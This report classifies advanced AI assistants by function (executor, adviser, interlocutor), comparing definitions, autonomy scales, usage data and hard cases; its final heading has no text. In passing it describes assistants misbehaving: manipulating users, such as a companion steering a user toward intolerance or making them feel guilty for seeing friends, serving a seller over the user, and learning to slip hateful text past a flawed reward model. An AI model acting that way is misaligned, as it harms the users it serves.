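# Classifying advanced AI assistants by function, and the risks of each role

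## What an advanced AI assistant is

An advanced AI assistant is a product that converses fluently, can adapt to its user, and takes on a role that a person might otherwise fill, such as secretary, programmer, legal researcher or friend. It runs on a foundation model, which is a large AI model trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks and products. OpenAI's ChatGPT is the most familiar example. Others include Harvey, which law firms use for legal work, and Replika, which people use for company.

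Programs that hold a conversation are much older than foundation models. ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s, turned a person's statements into questions, and some later systems could book a restaurant table and do little else. These early systems mostly drew their sentences from templates and handwritten rules (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, 2024). Apple's Siri and Amazon's Alexa then brought voice assistants to phones and household speakers, using narrow AI for tasks such as matching a spoken request to one of a set of known intents. Newer assistants differ from Siri and Alexa in three ways, according to Smakman's *AI assistants* (2024). Their conversation can be hard to tell from a person's, they retain more of a user's history for longer, and they can carry out more complicated actions online, such as filling in a multi-part form.

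### Two definitions

Gabriel and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind or Google, define an AI assistant as an "artificial agent with a natural language interface" whose function is "to plan and execute sequences of actions on the user's behalf", in one or more domains and in line with the user's expectations.

An advanced AI assistant is an agent: it perceives its surroundings and acts on them with some autonomy to reach a goal, unlike a calculator, which is only a tool that does one job in a fixed way. Its interface must let it ask clarifying questions as well as take orders. Because it acts on the user's behalf, it may choose the steps but not the goal. It must also act in line with the user's expectations, which takes more than obedience, since an assistant can follow an instruction to the letter in a way the user would never have foreseen. It should avoid such surprises and check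 with the user before trying anything out of the ordinary.

Gabriel and colleagues doubt that a phrase as new as "AI assistant" has a settled meaning, so they build a definition that will be useful in ethical and political argument. Philosophers call this conceptual engineering. They define an assistant by its function, meaning what its developers intend it to do, rather than by its capability. Someone whose job is to recommend goods is a sales assistant even if they do it badly, and an AI assistant that sends a disastrous email is still an assistant, though a malfunctioning one. A definition by capability would imply that the system had never been an assistant. The definition also contains no moral test, so a product can count as an assistant without doing its user any good.

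The second definition comes from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute that studies data and AI. Its project page, *How can (A)I help?*, loosely describes a language interface that deals with the user in a human-like manner and *potentially* takes actions for them. The Institute's 2025 report *Delegation Nation* defines "advanced" more exactly. It drops action from the definition and requires a foundation model, fluent conversation, personalisation (adapting the assistant's behaviour to one user) and a human-like role in relation to that user.

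Both definitions require conversation. In practice both also require a large language model, the kind of foundation model that works with text. Only the Institute includes this in its definition, but Gabriel and colleagues expect that nothing else will have the necessary command of language. The definitions differ mainly on purpose. Gabriel and colleagues require an assistant to act for a user, while the Institute requires it to fill a role, which can consist entirely of talk. The Institute also makes personalisation a defining feature. For Gabriel and colleagues it is a matter of degree, and an assistant may be personal (one user), semi-personal (a family or a small firm) or impersonal (anyone who meets some condition, such as being a customer with a question).

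Four products show what each definition lets in.

| Product | Gabriel and colleagues | Ada Lovelace Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Old voice assistant | Borderline: acts on request but hardly plans | Out: no foundation model, no fluent conversation |
| Shop's support bot, built on a foundation model | In, as an impersonal assistant | Borderline: fills a clerk's role but adapts little to the customer |
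| Coding agent | In: the clearest case | In when it works like a colleague; doubtful when it runs unattended |
| Companion app | Out, on a strict reading | In: the clearest case |

Older voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa are a hard case for Gabriel and colleagues' functional definition. Gabriel and colleagues call them AI assistants, and if intended function decides what qualifies, a system meant to help ought to qualify even if it plans badly. Only the word "advanced" excludes them, and the paper explains that word by generality, scope of action and autonomy, which are capabilities. The functional definition therefore needs a capability test, at least for borderline cases like these.

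The support bot closely matches the paper's example of an impersonal assistant, an app that gives customer-service advice to anyone who needs it. The paper counts looking things up as action, so a bot that only answers questions about returns can qualify. It is somewhat unclear whether the bot acts for the customer or the shop, since the shop pays for it and writes its instructions, and a customer who wants a refund may not share the shop's goals. The bot fits the Institute's definition less well because it lacks personalisation, unless it remembers customers between visits. An older bot that walks people through a fixed menu meets neither definition.

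A coding agent is a program that writes software, runs it and corrects the mistakes. It fits the first definition better than anything else because the user states a goal and the agent works out the steps. Whether it fits the second depends on how people use it. It is something like a junior colleague to a programmer who discusses problems with it and whose habits it has stored, but the same system has little conversation with anyone when it fixes reported bugs overnight.

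The two definitions classify the companion app differently, because conversation is its whole service. Counting each reply as an action would bring the app under the first definition, but then nearly any chatbot would qualify and the clause would exclude very little. Yet Gabriel and colleagues list companions and counsellors among the roles they expect assistants to fill, and they devote whole chapters to human-likeness and to relationships, so their subject is wider than their definition. The Institute's definition is the better starting point for sorting assistants by function because it leaves open whether a product acts for its user, advises or converses, while a definition that requires action settles this in advance.

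### Assistant, chatbot, agent, companion

Smakman notes that people often use "assistant", "chatbot" and "AI agent" interchangeably. Companies also use the terms loosely. Meta calls Muse a "personal AI agent" in *Introducing Muse* (2026), while OpenAI describes Dots, a rival that does much the same work, as "proactive personal assistants" in *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*.

The terms "chatbot", "agent", "companion" and "assistant" are still worth distinguishing, though a single product such as ChatGPT can fit all four. A chatbot is any program that people talk to, whether it runs on a handful of rules or on a foundation model. The word describes only the interface, and a chatbot may do nothing except reply. "Agent" describes how a system works. An agent pursues a goal through a series of steps that it chooses as it goes, and it may never talk to a person if its job is, for example,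 to monitor a company's servers. A companion is a conversational product that serves as a friend, partner or confidant. Some companions are designed for that role, while others are products sold for office work that users have come to confide in. "Assistant", in the Institute's sense, is the broad term for a product in a human-like role, and it covers most companions and many agents and chatbots.

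### From foundation model to assistant

Developers first train a model to predict the next word in a vast body of text, much of it from the internet. After "Someone opened the", the model should rate "door" as more likely than "chair". Nobody has to label the text by hand, because the right answer is the word that comes next. The trained model gives a probability for each possible next word. Software then picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. At this stage the model is very good at continuing documents, but it is not yet an assistant. It may continue a question with an answer or with more questions, because both patterns occur in documents.

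The simplest way to make a language model act as an assistant is to place instructions ahead of the user's message that describe how the assistant should behave. The model then continues the text accordingly. Engineers call this prompting, and it leaves the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) unchanged. It is also cheap, so a small company can rent a large company's model and instruct it to act as a shop clerk or a devoted friend. According to Smakman, smaller firms were already building assistants for mental health care, financial advice and legal services on models such as OpenAI's GPT-4 by 2024.

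Further training makes the behaviour more dependable, and Gabriel and colleagues describe the methods in use in 2024. In fine-tuning, developers continue the training on examples of good conversations. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's replies, and developers use the ratings to train a second model, called a reward model, to score conversations. They then adjust the first model so that its replies score higher. A variant replaces many of the human raters with an AI model that checks replies against a written list of principles, or "constitution". Both forms of reinforcement learning depend on accurate scores. If a reward model has learned that hate speech usually names a group, it will give lower scores to harmless sentences that name one, and the assistant can learn to produce hateful sentences that don't.

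Tools let the assistant act as well as write. The developer tells the model which commands are available, such as a web search or a calendar lookup. The surrounding software detects those commands in the model's output, runs them and returns the results to the model as text. Gabriel and colleagues give the example of booking a restaurant. The assistant asks about cuisine, place and time, checks the user's calendar for clashes, searches the web, offers some options, and then fills in and submits the restaurant's booking form.

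That errand already requires the user to connect a calendar account. Once the user also links email, shopping and bank accounts, the assistant can read private information and act in the user's name. How much harm or good it can do then depends as much on those permissions as on the model.

Memory is the last addition. A model does not by itself carry anything over from one conversation to the next. It works from its context window, the text it can take in at one time. Longer windows hold more of a user's history, and many products also save notes about the user and add the relevant ones to the text before the model replies. As a result, two people who ask the same question may get different answers.

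Most of what makes a product a clerk, an adviser or a friend is therefore added after the foundation model is finished. For this reason, Gabriel and colleagues suggest that the ethical requirements for a foundation model may not be the right ones for an assistant. A single assistant can also use several models. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Dots now send different tasks to different underlying models to save computing power, while the user still deals with what looks like one assistant.

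### The products of late 2026

General chat products have by far the largest audience. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), 1.2 billion people were using ChatGPT each week in November 2026. Mass-market personal agents, which keep their access to a person's accounts and continue working between conversations, were new that autumn.

Meta released Muse in the United States on 8 September. It runs on its own computer in the cloud and can browse the web, send email and book travel. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told analysts on 21 October that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set it up (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*). A quarter of adopters used it daily, which would be about 2.5 million people if "adopters" means everyone who set it up. Shopping was the most common use, with an average purchase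 of more than $200. Basic use is free, and Meta plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them make a sale.

Weekly use is a better guide to a product's popularity than set-ups, which overstate it. The Information's *Meta's Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* cites internal data from some weeks after the launch, when more than 3 million people were giving Muse at least one prompt a week and more than 4 million were using it in some way. Those who used it without prompting it presumably read what it had done or suggested. These figures predate Muse's UK launch, which Hutchinson (2026) reported on 24 November in *Meta expands Muse to the U.K.*, amid concerns about the user data Muse may be accessing.

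OpenAI launched Dots on 29 September. *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT* (Riley, 2026) gives the fullest account of how they work. Each Dot has a cloud computer, which its owner can open at any time to watch it work. It can reach more than 4,000 apps, learns its owner's preferences from feedback and, with permission, can also work on the owner's laptop. When it has no assigned task, it looks for ways to help. During that time it can read the owner's connected apps but cannot send or change anything. Actions that could affect accounts or share information must first pass an automatic review, and a separate monitoring system can stop the agent.

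At first only subscribers to the more expensive plans could use Dots. On 2 December OpenAI extended them to its $20-a-month plan and, for the first time, to the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area, as Forlini reported. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that Dots can also now sign in to websites through a password manager. OpenAI's figure of 1.2 billion is for ChatGPT as a whole, so it does not show how many people have a Dot.

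OpenAI keeps the user most closely involved when the agent spends money. Its payment feature, ChatGPT Wallet, is open only to customers in the US and gives the agent a token instead of the card number. The user reviews the items and the total, chooses a card, and approves each purchase with a check such as a face or fingerprint scan. Steele (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, also reports that OpenAI intends to give agents more control eventually and that some retailers have banned agents.

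Instinct, a startup that Noah Shinn founded in 2025, has an assistant that users text or phone instead of opening an app. The assistant uses its own phone line and computer to book tables, negotiate bills, cancel subscriptions and order groceries. It had passed 100,000 users by late September, according to *Instinct's $10 Billion Bet* (2026), from Nexithon Technologies, an investment blog that is not a very reliable source. Muse had far more users, but investors had just valued Instinct at $10 billion.

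Some of the work these agents do is hard to classify because a single task can move from acting to advising and back. In one of OpenAI's examples, a Dot notices that a television its owner bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, looks up the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the owner approves.

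## Three functions: acting, advising and conversing

Companies have released assistants for practical tasks such as web browsing and office administration, for legal advice, for mental health support and therapy, and for companionship, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute. What the user gets differs from one to the next. A person who hands over a form wants it filled in, a person with a legal question wants to know what to do, and a person who opens a companion app mostly wants to talk. Three functions cover these cases:

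- An executor is an assistant in so far as it takes actions in the world on the user's behalf.
- An adviser is an assistant in so far as it tells the user what to do or believe and leaves the action to the user.
- An interlocutor is an assistant in so far as the conversation is itself the service, and its effect is on the user's feelings, beliefs or relationships.

Companions are interlocutors, and *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) describes their role as forming bonds like those people have with family, friends and romantic partners.

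The Government Digital Service's *What human agency can teach us about designing agentic AI systems* draws on conversations with carers, teachers, birth doulas, charity workers and others, and lists advising people and acting on their behalf as separate things that human agents do. Google DeepMind (2024) likewise expects assistants to influence people's goals both through the information and advice they give and through the actions they take. Neither treats keeping people company as a separate function, so the scheme needs a third one, conversing.

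*The Future of Agentic AI*, by the DRCF, a forum of four UK regulators, uses two classes: agentic systems, which plan and carry out actions, and standard generative AI, which responds to queries and creates outputs. That may be enough if autonomy is the main worry, but it puts an AI tax adviser and a virtual girlfriend in the same class, even though they can hurt people in quite different ways. The software company Salesforce uses three classes that match this report's more closely: task-oriented, decision-making and conversation-oriented assistants. "Executor", "adviser" and "interlocutor" are descriptive labels, and other writers divide assistants differently.

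### The first-effect test

An assistant's function depends on where its output first takes effect. The assistant is an executor if the output first changes something outside the conversation, such as a bank account or another person's inbox. It is an adviser if the output first affects a decision the user makes, and an interlocutor if it first affects the user's state of mind.

An executor may work entirely in text, because text can change other people's legal positions. *Agentic AI*, by the law firm Ashfords, gives the examples of a procurement assistant that compares suppliers' terms and one that accepts amendments and sends notices under existing contracts. Both produce text, but the comparison has no effect until a buyer uses it, whereas a notice can change two firms' legal positions as soon as it arrives.

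The line between a decision and a state of mind is harder to draw. Anything a person reads has some effect on their mind, so on a literal reading of the test every adviser would be an interlocutor. The difference is whether the user can accept or reject what the assistant offers. Advice answers a question the user is deciding, including whether to believe something, and it usually has no further effect if the user rejects it. A conversation can leave someone calmer, or more suspicious of their neighbours, without ever presenting a proposal they could reject.

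The test counts only an assistant's first effect, because later effects can be of any kind. A comforting conversation may give someone the courage to leave a job, which will change their bank balance, but that does not make the assistant an executor. If later effects counted, nearly all assistants would perform all three functions nearly all the time, and the test would be useless for classifying them.

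Sometimes an assistant fails by producing no output. Policy Horizons Canada's government foresight paper *AI agents could act as a personal assistant with minimal guidance* (2025) includes failing to act among the mistakes a personal agent could make, along with ordering something its user did not want. In such cases, the test has to apply to the output the assistant should have produced. An assistant that misses a bill payment has failed as an executor, and one that never mentions the bill to a user who asked for a budget has failed as an adviser.

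### Savings and a debt

Suppose a user has £6,000 in savings that earn 4% a year and owes £4,000 on a credit card that charges 24%. The user asks an assistant for help.

As an executor, the assistant moves £4,000 from the savings account to the card, and the user only has to ask. Over a year, the debt would have cost about £960 in interest and the savings would have earned £160, so the transfer leaves the user about £800 better off.

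As an adviser, the assistant might recommend paying off £3,000 now, keeping £3,000 for emergencies, and clearing the last £1,000 in five monthly payments of about £212. No money has moved yet, and the user can follow the plan, change it, ask someone else about it, or ignore it.

As an interlocutor, the assistant talks with the user about the worry. Perhaps the user has stopped opening the card statements and has not told a partner about the debt. The assistant listens, says that many people go through this, and asks what makes the statements so hard to open. The conversation changes neither balance, but the user feels less ashamed and sleeps better afterwards.

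The user may also have a £3,000 tax bill due next week that the assistant does not know about. The executor has left only £2,000 in savings, so the user would be £1,000 short and might have to borrow again, possibly on worse terms. The adviser's plan would leave just enough to pay the bill, but nothing for the emergencies that money was meant to cover. The user can correct this plan before any money moves, but that makes them safer than they were with the executor only if they remember the bill. The interlocutor's conversation has no direct cost, but a user who feels better afterwards may leave the envelopes shut for another few months, at about £80 a month in interest.

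The missing fact is the same each time. What changes is who has a chance to notice it, and when.

### Why one model can serve all three

One model can write an instruction to the bank, a repayment plan or a kind reply, because all three are text. The function of each depends on where the text goes and what the user does with it.

An assistant becomes an executor only when a developer connects the model to something it can change and the user gives permission. Engineers can check the software's records to see whether the assistant acted, for example by moving money, or only produced text. They can also prevent it from acting by withholding the connection, since an assistant that isn't connected to the bank cannot make a transfer, whatever the model writes.

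No technical setting separates an assistant that advises from one that converses, and the same sentence can serve both functions. A user weighing up a repayment plan may treat "Most people in your position clear this within a year" as evidence, while a user lying awake at night may take comfort from it. A provider may be able to guess from the conversation which user it has, but it cannot tell from the model, the instructions or the permissions.

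The classes sort uses as well as products because people don't always use a product for what it was designed to do. *Cruel companionship* (Muldoon and Parke, 2025) describes people turning to general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Claude for emotional support and something close to therapy, while others use apps such as Replika and Character.ai, whose makers offer friendship or romance from the start. The Bennett School of Public Policy at Cambridge (2025) says that millions of people use AI as a daily companion, although developers designed it to speed up useful tasks. Sorting by product alone would class most of these people as users of office software.

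Some products do not fit a single category, even when classified by their makers' intended uses. *Mapping the Parasocial AI Market* (2025), a study of companion products, has a "mixed-use" category for those with more than one intended use. It puts Snapchat there because the app is a social network that includes an AI companion.

An assistant's design shows which functions its maker expects or at least makes easy. Giving the assistant a face, a name and a flirtatious manner invites a different kind of use from connecting it to a brokerage account. But one has to look at a conversation to know which function the assistant performed in it.

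### Hard cases

*UK Laws Do Not Provide Effective Protection From Chatbot Harms* (Smakman, 2025) describes the scenarios that the Ada Lovelace Institute and the law firm AWO used to test UK law. All five cases below except the tutor closely resemble those scenarios.

A therapy chatbot is mainly an interlocutor, because people use it to feel different. It becomes an adviser as soon as it recommends anything. Smakman's earlier article mentions a mental health helpline whose chatbot gave harmful dieting advice to people with eating disorders who had come for emotional support.

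In the Institute's scenario, a wellbeing assistant seems emotionally attuned but misses the signs that a user is getting worse, and does not direct the user to professional help. The assistant may have conversed warmly, but it failed to give advice ("see a doctor this week") or take an action, such as alerting a clinician. A human therapist is expected to talk, advise and occasionally alert others to a danger, so a product that takes over the therapist's role but only talks does only part of the job.

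**A tutor** fits the scheme least well. When it tells a pupil that a comma is wrong, it is an adviser, since the pupil can accept or dispute the correction. But much of good tutoring consists of questions and practice, which improve an ability, such as doing algebra, rather than inform a decision. Classing this kind of tutor as an interlocutor requires stretching "state of mind" to include abilities, which are not quite feelings or beliefs. It also puts maths tutors in the same class as virtual romantic partners. The classification is still defensible, because the exchange is the service and an answer sheet would be a poor substitute.

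It is also somewhat unclear who the user is. In the Government Digital Service's example, parents enlist a tutor because their children need extra help at school. The parents have delegated a task, while the children are having a conversation. The test applies to whoever receives the output, in this case the children.

**A shopping assistant that recommends and then buys** is easier to classify if one classifies each output separately. It is an adviser when it makes the recommendation, which first affects the user's decision. After the user approves, it becomes an executor and places the order, which first takes effect at the shop.

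However, the assistant sometimes acts without this approval. If a user tells it to reorder coffee whenever the tin runs low and to spend no more than £10, the assistant chooses a brand without first recommending it to the user. The whole task then falls under the executor role, including the choice of brand, which would have been advice if the assistant had asked the user to approve it.

The test also doesn't settle whose interests the assistant serves. *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025) distinguishes a representative, who acts for one party as a lawyer should, from a go-between, who moves between the parties. Platforms such as Amazon stand between buyers and sellers and take a cut of the exchange. A shopping assistant that serves as a go-between can recommend and buy exactly as a representative would, with the same first effects, and still favour the seller. In the Institute's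 scenario, an assistant that manages purchases and investments makes decisions that are not in the user's best financial interests. We can identify where the loss first appears by classifying the assistant as an executor, but a fuller account would also need to include the provider's incentives.

The test looks most fragile when a user sends a drafted letter unread. Suppose a tenant asks the assistant for a reply to a housing claim, then emails it to the housing office without reading it. Formally, the assistant is an adviser, because its draft is a recommendation and the letter goes nowhere until the tenant decides to send it. But the tenant decides to send a reply without knowing what it says, so any mistake reaches the housing office exactly as it would if the assistant had emailed the office itself.

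Gabriel and colleagues contrast an agent that carries out delegated tasks with a technology that works as an extension of the user's own mind. An assistant is closer to an extension of the mind when the tenant argues with its draft and rewrites it, but if nobody reads the draft, the task has effectively been delegated. *The social consequences of AI delegation*, a preprint, suggests more broadly that people may be starting to use language models in place of their own deliberation, though it calls the evidence for actual delegation uneven. Smakman notes that several UK lawyers were found in 2025 to have cited cases that AI had invented, which a check of the citations should have caught.

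In the case of the unread letter, it seems better to keep classing the assistant as an adviser, because the user had the power to check the letter and stop it, and to describe the failure as over-reliance, meaning that the user trusted the assistant more than its reliability warranted and so left its errors unchecked. This classification identifies the user's review as the safeguard that failed; it doesn't imply that the review worked. One could instead class the assistant as an executor, because nobody judged its work before it took effect, but its function would then depend on whether the user had read the letter, which neither the provider nor the housing office can know.

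**A companion that talks politics** may never recommend how to vote. In the Institute's scenario, a user discusses many topics with an AI companion, which gradually reflects and reinforces one ideological stance until the user's views become more intolerant. The user never asks for advice on what to believe and then weighs it up. The companion is an interlocutor throughout, because its first effect is on the user's state of mind.

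A chatbot acts as an adviser when a voter asks it which candidate to choose. The Dutch data protection authority warned against this practice in October 2025 because it considered the advice unreliable and biased. The companion's user may end up voting the same way, but has less reason to look for a second opinion than a voter who asked for advice and knows they received it.

### Where the functions overlap

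The functions overlap most in the political companion, because advice and conversation can both change beliefs. Influence counts as advice when the user considers and accepts an explicit claim, and as conversation when the user's outlook changes slowly over months of friendly talk. Many exchanges fall in between, such as when a friend-like assistant mentions, while chatting about something else, that a certain newspaper cannot be trusted.

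A single output can also have two first effects. "You've done nothing shameful, and I'd pay the card off before anything else" comforts and recommends at once. *Mapping the Parasocial AI Market* observes that even transactional companions, which lack overt emotional design, can move their users through simulated give and take, and that users may feel they ought to give time, energy or money in return.

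The function may also look different to different people. Ashfords describes a customer support agent with the authority to explain cancellation rights or make statements about how a product performs. For the customer this is advice, which they may use in deciding whether to cancel, but for the business it can be closer to an action, because its software has made a statement to an outsider on its behalf. Both descriptions are correct, so the test gives a single answer only once the user is specified.

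Each definition includes the phrase "in so far as", so an assistant can belong mostly to one class and partly to another, and no fourth class is needed.

### Personalisation as a second axis

The three functions do not describe how far an assistant is personalised to its user. Personalisation can be slight or extensive within any of them, and it can draw on stored memories, profiles, connected accounts or training. The Institute's definition, which the law firm Wiggin quotes in *Advanced AI Assistants*, also lists personalisation separately from the human-like role.

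The case for personalisation also applies whatever an assistant's function. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment of Large Language Models*, start from the fact that hundreds of millions of people use large language models and differ in their values, politics and how they like to be spoken to, while a few developers and researchers typically set the norms for everyone. Those differences matter as much when an assistant spends money as when it gives an opinion or makes conversation.

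The user with the savings and the debt could meet any of six assistants:

| Function | Little personalisation | Much personalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Executor | Moves £4,000 because the user told it to | Finds the tax bill in the user's email and moves only £3,000 |
| Adviser | Gives a general rule: pay off the debt with the highest interest rate first | Proposes a plan around the user's pay day, coming bills and dislike of a low balance |
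| Interlocutor | Offers the reassurance it would offer anyone in debt | Remembers that the user once hid a debt from a partner, and asks how things are at home |

Personalisation is distinct from access. The executor in the left-hand column can empty a savings account with almost no information about its owner, while the interlocutor in the right-hand column has been told a painful family secret but cannot move any money.

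The two axes are not wholly independent, though. An assistant that has learned its user's preferences well, as with the coffee order, can stop asking about them and make choices as an executor that it once put to the user as an adviser. Companions also tend to fall in the right-hand column, since it is hard to keep up a friendship with someone who forgets every conversation. But ELIZA belongs in the left-hand column, because it was an interlocutor with hardly any personalisation.

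## Other ways of sorting assistants

Other writers sort assistants by what people ask of them, how long they work without checking with anyone, how much they can change in the world, or their relationship with the user. Three imaginary products make the schemes easier to compare. A bill-payer settles its owner's regular bills from a bank account and asks only about bills over £200. A tax adviser answers questions about tax returns but cannot file one. A companion chats with its user every evening and remembers what they talked about, but has no tools and never starts a conversation.

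### The older division

Before foundation models, researchers commonly divided dialogue systems into task-oriented, question-answering and social systems, a division now mostly of historical interest. *Combodied Agents* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how early task-oriented systems interpreted a request, kept track of a limited set of facts, and queried a database built for one domain. Question-answering systems searched a body of text for a fact, and social systems tried to keep a conversation going.

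These were different programs, so an engineer could classify a system by how it was built. That stopped working once one model could do all three jobs. The old names still correspond roughly to executor, adviser and interlocutor. But some task-oriented systems only looked up information, such as train times, and changed nothing in the world, and question-answering systems supplied facts without recommending anything.

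### What people ask for

The most detailed figures on how people divide their use of assistants come from ChatGPT. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) sampled one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025. They covered only consumer accounts and excluded deleted conversations, users who gave their age as under 18, and people who had opted out of having their messages used for training.

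None of the researchers read the messages. Software removed personal details, and a language model then labelled each message according to written definitions, using up to ten earlier messages as context. The researchers checked the model's labelling by comparing it with people's on a public collection of chatbot conversations.

| Category | What the user wants | All messages | Work messages |
|---|---|---|---|
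| Asking | Information or advice | 49% | 35% |
| Doing | A piece of output, or a task performed | 40% | 56% |
| Expressing | Neither of these | 11% | 9% |

Asking makes up a large share of ChatGPT use and is close to the adviser role. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* takes that share as a sign that people value the product most as an adviser.

"Doing" is easier to misread because its definition includes drafting text, with examples such as making an email more formal, drafting a report and writing code. In each case the user receives something to use or throw away, so most of this is advice by the first-effect test. The 40% doesn't measure how many messages led ChatGPT to act in the world, and the study doesn't report that share. A clumsy draft and a payment to the wrong person would both count as doing, even though the user can still delete the draft.

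Expressing corresponds only loosely to conversation as a service. It covers messages that fit no other category, including greetings and thanks. A message asking why a friend has stopped calling counts as Asking, even if the user wants company more than an answer. A separate classification by topic put relationships and personal reflection at 1.9% of messages, and games and role play at 0.4%. Chatterji and colleagues contrast these figures with an estimate by Zao-Sanders, drawn from online posts and articles, that therapy and companionship are the most common use of generative AI. They think those sources were unrepresentative, which is plausible, since people are more likely to post about confiding in an AI than about having it reword an email.

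But at the June 2025 volume of about 2.6 billion messages a day, 1.9% of ChatGPT's traffic is roughly 50 million messages. The 1.9% figure also omits teenagers and everyone who uses a dedicated companion app.

The share of use devoted to each kind of task differs greatly between products. Chatterji and colleagues found that 4.2% of ChatGPT messages concerned programming, while Handa and colleagues at Anthropic found that 33% of work-related Claude conversations did. Chatterji and colleagues attribute the gap partly to the two products' different users. The percentages also have different bases, because the Claude analysis included only conversations that might involve an occupational task.

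OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports from newer data that people are more than twice as likely to use ChatGPT for doing at work as outside it, and that asking remains the largest category outside work. This comparison is between two settings, so it doesn't show the change over time that the title suggests. In the 2025 study, asking was growing faster than doing.

The running dataset, OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), extends to September 2026 but still excludes business accounts and the coding agent Codex. It therefore omits much of the work in which an assistant acts and says little. Counting messages also leaves out what agents do unprompted. If the bill-payer settles ten bills on its own, its owner has sent no messages to classify.

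### How much the assistant does alone

Scales of autonomy are older than AI assistants. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for controlling undersea equipment remotely. The best-known scale derived from it is the set of levels that carmakers and regulators use for self-driving cars.

The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, has a simple four-level scale of AI autonomy. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) presents it alongside three others. At the first level, a system only makes recommendations. At the second, it acts if a person approves. At the third, it acts unless a person stops it, and at the fourth, it acts with nobody involved. All advisers, good or bad, fall on the first level, while executors are spread across the other three.

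In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to work without its user. They name each of their five levels after the user's role, and illustrate them all with the same request for help in understanding how generative AI has affected the US economy.

| Level | The user's part | What happens with the request |
|---|---|---|
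| 1 | Operator | The user does the research; the agent suggests search terms and summarises on demand |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both work from a shared plan, and the user can take over any piece of it |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks for the user's views; the user can comment or pause it but not take over |
| 4 | Approver | The agent stops only when it is stuck, for example at a login page, or needs a decision signed off |
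| 5 | Observer | The agent delivers a finished report; the user can watch, or switch it off |

The model, the tools and the request stay the same at every level, which illustrates the paper's main argument that designers choose how much autonomy an agent has. Even a very capable agent can work at level 1. Autonomy also differs from the range of things an agent can do. An agent whose only tool is a calculator could run unsupervised all day without affecting anything else.

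Their proposed test fits this argument less well. An agent attempts a task alone, and if it fails, a person gives it more and more help until it passes. The less help it needs, the higher its level. But the help an agent needs depends heavily on its ability, while the definition is about how much involvement the designer intended.

Autonomy levels help in judging when a user can catch a mistake. If an executor had to show its user a £4,000 transfer before making it, the user would have a chance to remember next week's tax bill, which they would not have with an executor at level 5. Feng and colleagues warn that users at level 4 can lose interest and approve whatever appears, making approval a formality. They suggest that an outside body certify the highest level at which an agent may operate. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* adopts their levels and requires stricter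 controls as autonomy rises.

The DRCF names its five tiers after the system instead of the user. A "tool" reacts and has no initiative or memory. An "assistant" plans a few steps but leaves execution to the user, and an "operator" completes a bounded piece of work once someone has authorised it. "Collaborators" and "autonomous actors" start and coordinate work with little approval. The overlap in names can mislead, since Feng and colleagues use "operator" for the person in charge, while the regulators use it for a fairly independent machine.

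In March 2026 the DRCF placed most products in the assistant and operator tiers, and considered the top two tiers largely theoretical. OpenAI's Dots, which look for work without being asked, now partly fit the description of a collaborator.

None of these scales works well for companions. Feng and colleagues designed theirs for tasks, and it would rate a companion that speaks only when spoken to as level 1, the least autonomous, even if that companion made its user feel guilty for going out with friends. A rule that tightened controls as autonomy rose would therefore apply the loosest controls to it. Letting the user start every conversation offers little protection, because a dependent user will keep starting them.

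Morris and colleagues, whose scale Lassiter and Bent also describe, try to link social risks to levels of autonomy. They link over-reliance to AI as a tool, targeted manipulation to AI as a consultant, and parasocial relationships (one-sided emotional bonds) to AI as a collaborator, with digital companions as the example. The last link seems forced, because at that level a person and a system coordinate goals and tasks as equals, and people can grow attached to a companion without sharing any task with it.

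### Several properties at once

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) scores agents from 0 to 5 on each of four properties: autonomy, efficacy (how far an agent can affect its environment), goal complexity, and generality (the range of tasks it can handle). It uses separate scores because a single scale cannot distinguish an agent that acts alone on trivial matters from one that acts alone on serious ones.

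Efficacy matters most for comparing roles. It combines the size of an agent's impact with the kind of environment it works in. Impact is constrained, intermediate or comprehensive. The environment is simulated, like a board game; mediated, meaning that the agent affects the outside world only through people; or physical. If *i* and *e* number these from 1 to 3, the published scores follow a simple rule:

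E = *i* + *e* − 1

A system that can only observe scores 0. Under this rule, an adviser with comprehensive influence over people's decisions would score 3 + 2 − 1 = 4, the same score Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give a Waymo self-driving car. Unlike autonomy scales, this scale allows for advice that is as consequential as action.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's profiles also show how much tools matter. ChatGPT-3.5, which could only chat, scores 2 for both autonomy and efficacy. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools such as browser control, scores 3 for both. Both models are old, but the comparison explains why Kasirzadeh and Gabriel want regulators to reassess a system whenever its tools or setting change. They also propose matching oversight to each property, with closer monitoring for more autonomous agents and stricter verification for those with complex goals.

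A bank transfer made by an assistant does not fit any of the three environments, because it is real, need not pass through a person, and moves no tangible object. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel place Claude's use of software tools somewhere between mediated and physical, and say the matrix needs refinement.

The other gap is that none of the paper's four profiles is of a companion, although it names Replika as an example of an agent and mentions that agents may become interlocutors, executors and sources of advice. A companion may affect only its user, whereas in a mediated environment the user is mainly the route by which a system's output reaches the world. The paper credits ChatGPT-3.5 with influencing human thinking, but a score of 2 cannot distinguish a user who has learned a tax rule from one who has stopped seeing friends.

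### Social relation and authority

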